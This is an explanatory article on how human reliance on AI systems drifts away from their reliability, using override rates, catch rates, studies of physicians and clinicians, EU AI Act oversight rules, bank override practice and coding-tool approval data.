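# Detecting and correcting drift in human reliance on AI: override rates, spot checks, planted errors and recovery after a failure

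## What it means for reliance to drift away from reliability

Reliance drift is a growing gap between how people rely on an automated system and how reliable that system is. The problem arises wherever an organisation has an artificial intelligence (AI) system produce a first version of the work and asks a person, the reviewer, to accept or reject each output. Hospitals do this with scans, and software firms do it with generated code. The arrangement assumes that the reviewer can correct the system's failures when they occur, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out. A team may be able to do so in its first month with a system but not a year later, even though nobody decided to work differently.

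A hypothetical accounts department receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An AI system assigns each invoice to a budget account, and a reviewer accepts or changes the assignment.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability, reliance and trust are used interchangeably in everyday speech, but they mean different things here. Reliability is the share of a system's outputs that are correct for the task as it is currently done where the system is used. A figure from the vendor's tests or from an earlier period may be a poor guide to it. Reliance is a person's behavior in accepting the output or acting on it. Trust is how dependable the person believes or feels the system is.

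The distinction between trust and reliance comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which began with cockpits, ships and factory control rooms. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), argued that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. That attitude shapes an intention, which turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, because an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may also have to rely on a system they trust little. A clerk with several hundred invoices to clear before lunch might be in this position.

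The same review set the standard by which most later work judges reliance, which is that trust should match what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Calibrated reliance applies this idea to behaviour instead of attitude. It rises and falls with the automation's reliability, with reviewers accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that the reviewer should reject, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring outputs that the reviewer should accept.

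Two of Lee and See's other terms help to explain how a good match between trust and capability can deteriorate. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. When it is low, a person responds only to long-term changes and will be slow to react if the system performs badly for a week.

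### Four cells and three rates

Each output is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or overrides it. To override is to reject the output or change it in substance; tidying the spelling of a supplier's name doesn't count. Those two distinctions make four cells. Suppose that in an ordinary month the accounts department fills them like this:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
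|---|---|---|---|
| AI output correct | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| AI output wrong | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 9,410 | 590 | 10,000 |

The AI was right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, so its reliability is 95%. The 190 needless overrides are under-reliance and the 100 accepted errors are over-reliance, so the team showed both in the same month.

Three rates follow from the table, and they have different denominators. The catch rate (c) is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override: 400 of 500, or 80%. The false-override rate (f) is the share of correct outputs that they override: 190 of 9,500, or 2%. The missed-error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted: 100 of 10,000, or 1%. (The override rate, O, pools both kinds of override, here 5.9%.)

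The missed-error rate is the one that the department's creditors and auditors will feel, and it is a product of two things:

missed-error rate = (1 − reliability) × (1 − c) = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

The rate of uncaught errors doubles if the system makes twice as many errors and people catch the same share of them. It also doubles if the system's error rate stays the same and the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. Anyone who sees only the doubled figure cannot tell which has happened.

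The catch rate in the table counts errors that reviewers stopped, but they may not have corrected all of them, since an override can move an invoice from one wrong account to another. The table also doesn't show whether reviewers checked the correct outputs they accepted or just clicked past them. Many researchers get around this second problem by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of that procedure. Few working teams could do this, since it means doing every task twice.

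Real figures can be much worse than the invented ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with the help of AI advice that was right on exactly 75% of the cars. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. Correct advice accounted for 20.8 of those percentage points and wrong advice for only 9.7, which gives a catch rate of about 39% and a false-override rate of about 28%. Their final judgments were right about 64% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all the advice. The participants were ordinary buyers who judged 16 cars each, and the study excluded professional dealers. Trained reviewers on familiar work ought to do better, but the experiment shows that having a person review AI advice does not always make the final decisions more accurate.

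It also shows that people can accept more advice without judging it better. Some participants saw the system's separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical specifications alongside its overall advice. They accepted correct advice more often (74.7% of the time against 69.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Their final accuracy was about two points higher, a difference too small for the study to establish. Any gain came from agreeing more often with a system that was usually right, and a team that looked only at final accuracy would have missed that participants caught a smaller share of the system's errors.

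A reviewer can accept outputs at the same rate as the system is right and still make poor decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten decisions, in which the system is right on seven. If a reviewer accepts exactly those seven outputs and overrides the other three, all ten final decisions are correct. If the reviewer instead accepts all three wrong outputs and four of the correct ones, only four final decisions are correct. A reviewer who cannot tell good outputs from bad and accepts 70% at random would, on average, keep 4.9 of the seven correct outputs and override 0.9 of the three wrong ones, for 5.8 correct decisions.

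*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates how much people rely on AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. It compares the actual person with an ideal one who relies on the AI equally often but always knows whether the AI or the human is more likely to be right in each case. Any loss relative to this ideal comes from failing to tell these cases apart, and relying more or less overall won't recover that loss. Drift can therefore mean that people come to accept too much or too little of the AI's advice overall, or that they accept about as much as before but get worse at choosing which advice to accept.

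### Routes to drift

Either side of the relation can move while the other stays put.

A system may get worse while people keep relying on it as before. For example, an email provider changes its spam filter, and real messages start landing in a junk folder that the mailbox's owner stopped checking years ago. Lee and See describe a more serious case, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the accounts department, suppose the system's errors double to 1,000 a month and reviewers keep overriding 590 outputs. Even if all 590 of those outputs were wrong, 410 errors would get through, compared with 100 before.

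People rely less on a system when feedback shows them that it is bad, but sometimes not by enough. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful AI assistant still persuaded participants 61% of the time when they had not been confident of their own answer. Its success rate fell to a level the experimenters could not distinguish from chance (21%) only among participants who were already very confident and got feedback on how bad the assistant was.

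A system may improve while people keep rejecting it. Someone who gave up on voice dictation years ago because it garbled too many messages still types everything, though the phone would now get nearly every word right. If the accounts system improved to 99% reliability, it would make 100 errors a month; reviewers who still overrode 590 outputs would be undoing at least 490 correct ones. This kind of drift is easy to overlook because nobody complains about a needless correction if the final work is right. In Raees and Papangelis's reading, research has also somewhat neglected it. Under-reliance has not gone away with better systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where human teams answered questions with AI help, the teams passed up 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice, while the AI misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Those figures have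 different bases and describe a single setting, but they show that teams can err more towards rejecting AI advice.

People may check a system's work less carefully over time even when its error rate hasn't changed. A secretary might check every set of minutes from an automatic transcription service against the recording in the first week, but send them out unread by the third month, even though the service makes as many mistakes as before. If the service made 500 errors a month and the department's catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, missed errors would rise from 100 a month to 250. Human-factors researchers call this lapse complacency. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, it affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

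Automation bias is a closely related problem in which people accept automated output instead of checking for themselves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that it can persist even when other information contradicts the system. It can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong output (an error of commission), such as accepting "office supplies" for an invoice that plainly describes a forklift, or to miss a problem the system didn't flag (an error of omission), such as a duplicate invoice that then gets paid.

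Finally, one visible error may cause a sudden swing in reliance. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver whose satellite navigation picks a slow route one morning. Most people would shrug off the same mistake if they had made it themselves, but many would hesitate to use the device again. Algorithm aversion means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. If one embarrassing payment pushed the department's false-override rate from 2% to 20%, reviewers would reject 1,900 correct assignments in a month. If the error reflects a real decline in reliability, however, calibrated reliance requires more overrides, and reviewers cannot tell from the error alone whether there has been one.

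### Why a trust questionnaire cannot establish calibration

The easiest check, asking reviewers how much they trust the system, cannot show whether their reliance still matches its reliability. Suppose they answer four out of five in both January and June. If the system was 95% reliable in both months, nothing is obviously wrong. If its reliability fell to 85% in between, the same answer now reflects too much trust. Calibration is the match between reviewers' behaviour and the system's reliability, and the questionnaire measures neither. A team has to measure both over the same period.

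Trust ratings can be compared with measured performance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) did this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who each rated 15 skin-lesion predictions from an AI system. The researchers then computed how far each person's ratings were from the system's actual performance on the cases that person had seen. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants also struggled to distinguish between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, which suggests that a questionnaire with separate items for each may be measuring one general impression several times. The ratings show whether people's judgments matched the system's performance, but not whether people would have accepted the right outputs.

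A survey may still help explain why reviewers behave as they do, but it is weak evidence that their reliance is sound. Researchers have been moving away from using surveys as such evidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for example, calls for measuring objective performance and recovery from errors alongside ratings of confidence and trust. Existing studies still reveal little about drift. Most of those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured one-off interactions, and 20 of the 22 used novices. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also notes a lack of agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use.

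Measuring reliability also assumes that someone can establish the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have extended calibration well beyond the problems where this is possible. Calibration needs a judge of correctness and a fixed reference point, but in many decisions people's goals are unclear at first or change as they talk to the system. The objection is strong for a decision like whether to drop a supplier, where no one could fill in the four cells with any confidence. An invoice is an easier case because the department's own rules determine which account it belongs to.

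## Why reviewers often fail to notice that a system has got worse

Experiments give little support to the idea that reviewers who see a system's output all day will reliably notice when more of it is wrong. Several have tested something close to this on physicians, who have long training and good reason to be careful. If reviewers did reliably notice, the accounts department would have little need to measure drift, because it could wait for someone to report a problem with the budget codes.

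### An AI that failed in stages

The most direct test is by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy fell in stages. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

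The participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them also gave an answer before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of those unassisted answers showed no significant change across the blocks, so the fall was not due to worse listening. After the session, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported that the system had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, only 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

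The same participants relied on the AI too little while it was good and too much once it was bad. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct final answer was an override, and the 58% is also the rate at which participants caught the AI's errors. In the first block, accepting every recommendation would have given them 90%. They scored 81%, which means that they overrode between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its one error.

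Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block. They met it in the later blocks, where the AI was so poor that it was easy to beat, but they failed the second because they would have done better without any recommendations.

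### Judging first did not help

Half the participants answered before seeing the recommendation. This was to test cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves before they can accept an answer. The reasoning is that an AI's answer can act as an anchor, so someone who has just read "normal" listens for signs of a normal heart. Committing to "abnormal" first should make it easier to see that the AI is wrong.

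Schlicker and colleagues expected the cognitive forcing group to override more of the AI's errors, but it didn't. In the last block, that group got 52% of the recordings right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap is only weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm.

Anchoring cannot fully explain the failure, because these participants had formed their own view and then gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. By the third block, they were less confident in their first answers, although those answers were as good as before. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. Across both groups, trust still averaged 3.03 on a five-point scale in the block where every recommendation was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians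 to question themselves before they questioned the AI.

Deferring to the AI was sensible on any single recording. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is right and the physician wrong on 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of recordings, and the reverse holds on 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. They disagree on 22.4% of recordings, and the AI is right in 86% of those disagreements, so a physician who believes the 96% figure should usually give way. But an AI that is always wrong would disagree with the physician on about 80% of recordings. The number of disagreements was the evidence of a malfunction, and a person who settles them one at a time may never count them.

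A smaller decline is even harder for reviewers to notice. Suppose ten reviewers share the accounts department's 10,000 invoices over 20 working days, or 50 each per day. If the system is right on 95% of invoices and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, each reviewer catches about two errors a day. If the system's errors double, that rises to about four. But even before the decline, a reviewer would catch four or more on about one day in seven by chance, so one such day is little evidence that the system has got worse. The change is clearer in the department's monthly total, which would rise from 400 to 800.

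Schlicker and colleagues describe several limits of their heart-sound study. The blocks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The AI's accuracy fell quickly to 0%, whereas a real malfunction might be slight or intermittent. The mismatched pictures were introduced at the same time as the 0% accuracy, so it is unclear which of them produced the result in the last block. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. The researchers think that fatigue and time pressure would probably make oversight harder in a real clinic.

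Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, but the results didn't change when the researchers controlled for experience. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes, experience gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues showed the radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from a new AI product, and then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the very experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The review warns against applying those figures to clinical practice, since the AI was simulated.

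### When outcomes contradict the AI

The heart-sound procedure never gave participants the right answer, but feedback might not have helped them much. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw an outcome after every decision, and this mostly failed to correct their view of the AI.

The participants, recruited online, imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, participants chose whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

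In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label, so the correct rating for the drug was 50 for both labels. The physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients and rated the drug at 69.5 for them, while they treated 56% of the "low" patients and rated it at 51.

The physicians' own choices helped make the false label look true. Because the drug worked and they gave it more often to the "high" group, about 65% of that group would recover on average, against 48% of the "low" group. To discover that the label was false, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. An accounts team could make the same mistake if its reviewers opened only the invoices that the system marked as uncertain. Every error they found would be among those invoices, so the marking would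 seem to work.

That excuse did not apply in the second experiment, with 118 other physicians. The drug now did nothing, and 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated it at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups respectively. On average they left 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, and could have seen that those patients recovered just as often without the drug.

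The physicians' deference to the AI is defensible, since they knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and medical training teaches people to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference, and that physicians might have given the outcomes more weight if the AI had been labelled "experimental". But deference explains the treatment choices better than the ratings, because physicians could follow the AI without believing at the end that a useless drug worked. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about drift, since the AI was wrong from the first patient and never changed. They show that people can see outcomes promptly, one after another, without combining them into a judgement of the system.

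### Whether the AI is to blame

Training in how AI goes wrong might have helped the physicians in these experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had such training, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of output from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

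The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Three of the six cases were the same for everyone, so if the two groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three altered cases was about twice the average. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

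The trial's title attributes the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would have had the same effect. The trial's design cannot settle this, because the comparison group also had AI advice, but without the errors. No group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, and none worked without advice.

An older experiment made that comparison, and it largely supports the objection. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong on two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the physicians were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy under either label, and the label made no significant difference to accuracy. The radiologists in the study rated the advice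 as poorer in quality when it was labelled as AI, but it swayed their diagnoses just as much.

Whether advice is labelled "AI" may matter less than whether people receive advice at all. If people follow wrong advice from any source, a course on the weaknesses of AI may leave much of the cause unaddressed. But a team worried about missed errors has just as many of them whatever the cause. Radiologists caught about half of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 38%, judging by Gaube and colleagues' figures. The experiment also predates conversational systems, whose fluent answers might persuade people more than a line of text beside an X-ray.

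The failures may be spread across reviewers rather than confined to a few credulous people whom a manager could retrain. Gaube and colleagues found that 28% of radiologists went wrong on both of the cases with bad advice and another 28% got both right, but about 25% would have landed in each group if every radiologist had had an even chance of catching each error. Two cases per person are too few to show who is vulnerable.

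### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, and it names automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the rule, requires the provider of such a system to supply it in a form that enables the people who oversee it to monitor its operation for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and to disregard or override that output.

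The rule does not apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products already under EU safety law. The second group includes medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Systems already in use before those dates come under the rule only if their design then changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A tool that sorts invoices would probably never count as high-risk.

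Enabling a person to stay aware of a bias is a modest requirement, and evidence is mixed on whether awareness changes behaviour. In the first two of three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people who had read a warning made fewer errors and followed biased recommendations less. In the third, warned participants still followed wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them, but they were less likely to repeat its bias later when working alone. The first experiment's warning gave precise figures and stressed how often the AI was wrong. The physicians in the heart-sound study had also read a figure, but it described the AI's success and was soon out of date. Explanations don't reliably protect people either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy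 by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them from its wrong advice.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a legal criticism that fits these results. The Act places the duty to address automation bias mainly on providers, although the bias also stems from the design of the work and the setting where people do it. A vendor can print a warning on the screen but can't control whether a clerk gets 50 invoices a day or 500. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to find out what share of a system's errors its overseers catch.

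Some later work has shifted its focus from reviewers' awareness to the form of the review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, for example, is a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians.

### From one session to a year of work

The longest run of cases in these experiments was 60 fictitious patients, and none of the experiments followed the same people over months of ordinary work with one system. Reviewers doing that work could be either more or less likely to notice that a system has got worse.

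In the accounts department, feedback arrives late and is incomplete. A budget holder may query a strange charge within a week, but a wrong code in a large account could go unnoticed until the year-end audit, or forever. Reviewers there still get more feedback than the heart-sound participants had, though much less than Vinas and colleagues provided. However, a real complaint comes with a name and a consequence, and it may prompt a reviewer to look back over similar cases in a way that a line on an experimenter's screen does not.

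Habit also affects whether reviewers notice a decline. The heart-sound participants had seen ten fairly good recommendations before the decline began. A reviewer who has seen a year of good recommendations has more reason to trust the next one, and perhaps less practice in working without the system. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long reliance on an accurate system may raise trust while eroding both skill and confidence. But a year of work also teaches people things that no participant had time to learn. An experienced clerk may know that the system always confuses two particular suppliers, and would be surprised by an error anywhere else. Colleagues who have each noticed something slightly odd during the week may also work out together that the system has changed.

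The experiments therefore cannot show how often experienced teams miss a decline, but they give a team good reason not to treat its reviewers' silence as evidence that the system is still working. Reviewers' override rates may be a better sign of a decline than their impressions. The heart-sound participants overrode between 9% and 29% of the AI's recommendations in the first block and 58% in the last. Most of them never noticed that the AI had got worse, although a tally of their overrides would have made the decline hard to miss.

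## Override rates and other traces of reviewer behaviour

Overrides rose clearly in the heart-sound study because the AI's performance collapsed within 40 recordings. Few offices will see such a clear-cut failure. If a system gets somewhat worse while its reviewers get somewhat less attentive, there are more errors to override but reviewers override a smaller share of them, so the monthly number of overrides may hardly change.

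### What to record

The accounts department needs a record of every invoice, including those reviewers accepted without comment, to learn anything from overrides. Each record should include the account the system proposed, the reviewer's decision and the size of any edit, so that the team can exclude spelling fixes from the override count.

When reviewers pick a reason code for each override from a short list, the team can tell "wrong account" from "needs splitting between two budgets". FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, advice for lenders from a company that sells credit scores, recommends removing vague codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". Busy reviewers would probably choose those most of the time.

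The record should also identify the reviewer, the type of task and the version of the system. A vendor may replace the model behind a tool without telling the accounts team, and a version number lets the team see whether a jump in overrides began with the change. Task type matters because a change in the mix of work can change the total number of overrides by itself. Suppose reviewers override 2% of 8,000 invoices from regular suppliers and 11.75% of 2,000 from new ones, which makes 160 + 235 = 395 overrides. If the next month brings 7,000 regular invoices and 3,000 new ones, overrides rise to about 493, although the system and the reviewers are performing as before on each type.

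### One rate, three unknowns

If r is reliability, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate, then justified overrides make up (1 − r)c of all outputs and needless ones make up rf. The override rate is the sum:

O = (1 − r)c + rf

Suppose the department's reviewers are less sharp than in the first table of invoices. The system is still right 95% of the time, but reviewers catch 60% of its errors and override 1% of its correct outputs. Of 10,000 invoices, the system gets 500 wrong. Reviewers override 300 of those, along with 95 of the 9,500 it gets right. That makes 395 overrides and 200 missed errors.

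Then the system's reliability slips to 90% and the catch rate falls to 30%. Now 1,000 invoices are wrong, and reviewers again override 300 of them. They also override 90 of the 9,000 correct ones, for a total of 390. A manager watching the override rate sees it go from 3.95% to 3.90%, while missed errors rise from 200 to 700.

The two changes nearly cancel in the override count, but they compound in the missed errors:

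| What changed | Reliability | Catch rate | False-override rate | Overrides | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 95% | 60% | 1% | 395 | 200 |
| System got worse | 90% | 60% | 1% | 690 | 400 |
| Attention faded | 95% | 30% | 1% | 245 | 350 |
| Both | 90% | 30% | 1% | 390 | 700 |
| System improved, reviewers grew wary | 99% | 60% | 3.4% | 397 | 40 |

The last row has almost the same override count as the baseline, but the system makes only 100 errors in this case, and most of the overrides undo correct work.

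The team cannot work out r, c and f from the override rate alone, however carefully it counts overrides, because one number cannot determine three unknowns. To estimate them separately, the team needs a second review of some accepted and some overridden outputs.

The formula also implies that, if c and f stay constant, each percentage point of reliability the system loses raises the override rate by c − f points. That is 0.59 points at the baseline, 0.29 with a catch rate of 30%, and zero if reviewers override wrong outputs no more often than correct ones. The override rate therefore gives the least warning of a failing system in teams that have stopped checking, which need it most.

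The right override rate depends on how often the system is wrong. A rate of 4% would be far too low for a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and too high for one that is wrong once in a hundred. Even a team that knows its system's error rate can use the override rate to calculate only a range for the accuracy of final decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues derive that range for decisions with two possible answers, where overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. In the baseline month, if all 395 overrides fell on wrong outputs, 9,895 final decisions would be correct. If they all fell on correct outputs, 9,105 would be. Final accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 91.05% to 98.95%. The upper figure is optimistic for invoices, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

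By the same reasoning, reviewers are certain to lower accuracy when the override rate exceeds twice the system's error rate. If the system makes 500 errors, at most 500 overrides can correct one. If reviewers make more than 1,000 overrides, more than 500 must have spoiled a correct output, and the department would have been more accurate if it had accepted everything. A low override rate cannot prove that reviewers lowered accuracy, because even a team that overrides nothing is as accurate as the system alone.

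### Approvals in a coding tool

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, can run commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026, its default setting prompted most users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Either explanation would produce that figure. If one command in a hundred deserved rejection, users who rejected 3% could be stopping every bad one. The 39% is equally hard to interpret, since someone may reject a workable plan because they want the job done another way. It does show that the tool's users are still willing to reject plans when they have something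 substantial to judge.

To test how reliable the approvals were, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

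The company was arguing for its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment, with less at stake than on their own projects. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Still, a catch rate near 13.6% would make the approval rate almost useless as a warning. If 1% of commands were dangerous, users who rejected 300 of 10,000 prompts would, at that catch rate, stop about 14 dangerous commands. If their catch rate then halved, the rejection rate would fall from 3.00% to 2.93%.

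People also change how they supervise the tool as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

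Anthropic thinks that experienced users have mostly changed how they supervise the tool. Beginners inspect each step before it happens and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the tool run, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong. This would be a sensible way to divide their attention, and the rise in interruptions is consistent with it.

The same figures are also consistent with fading attention. Users who turn off approval prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise while total corrections fall. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool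 enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, played down the rise, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

A fall in interventions can be appropriate, because people whose reliance is calibrated would intervene less as the AI improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

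Choosing between the two readings requires the catch rate under each way of working, and the August study gives it only for prompts. If users who read prompts stop about one dangerous command in seven, they lose little protection by turning the prompts off, which makes the change of method look more reasonable. But these data don't show how many dangerous commands a watching user would stop, and an interruption may come after the damage.

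### How banks handle overrides

Banks have counted overrides for decades. A credit-scoring model gives each loan applicant a number, and the bank sets a cut-off below which it will not normally lend. A loan officer makes a high-side override by refusing someone who scored above the cut-off, and a low-side override by lending to someone who scored below it.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, recommended separate rates for the two. Under the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refuses, and the low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom it approves. If 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and the bank refuses 40, its high-side rate is 4%. If 500 score below and it approves 25, its low-side rate is 5%.

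The guidance also divided overrides by reason. Policy overrides follow a special rule that management has set for certain applications. Informational overrides rest on information the model lacks, such as an applicant's large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides come from "gut feeling". The OCC wanted banks to track how each type turned out and to phase out overrides that they could not show to be effective. An accounts team could use nearly the same list. Repeated informational overrides would suggest that the system needs another input, and the team could check repeated intuitive ones first for needless corrections.

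Some banks sent applicants with middling scores, say between 190 and 210, to an analyst and left those cases out of their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate, because overrides among marginal applicants help show how well the model judges them. A team makes the same mistake if it leaves invoices the system has marked as uncertain out of its override rate.

Bank supervisors did not name one correct override rate. The OCC thought that a reasonable rate depended on the product, what the bank used the model for, and how far the bank had moved from human judgement to automated decisions. It accepted that overrides might rise after a bank introduced a new system, until staff gained confidence in it. The FDIC (2024), another US bank regulator, makes the same allowance in a chapter of its credit-card examination manual dated 2007. The manual also warns that a high volume of overrides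 "is equivalent to having no cut-off score".

Low-side overrides are easier to track because the bank makes the loan and finds out whether the borrower repays, whereas an applicant it turned away leaves no repayment record. FICO suggests that a bank with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of those applicants to see how the loans perform. The accounts department has an advantage because it keeps the invoice and the system's proposal whichever way the reviewer decided, and can check both later.

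The Basel Committee (2022), which sets international banking standards, requires banks that rate borrowers with their own models to identify overrides and track their performance separately. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a wiki entry on rating models under European Union rules, adds a comparison of the model's performance before and after overrides. Both are good tests of whether overriding helps, but neither would reveal the drift in the running example. In the baseline month, 300 of 395 overrides (76%) were justified, compared with 300 of 390 (77%) after the drift. If every justified override also put the invoice in the right account, overriding added a net 205 correct decisions before the drift and 210 after it. By either test, the reviewers are doing slightly better. The measure of reliance quality that Schoeffer and colleagues propose, which places actual accuracy between the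 worst and best possible for a given override rate, also rises, from 0.76 to 0.77.

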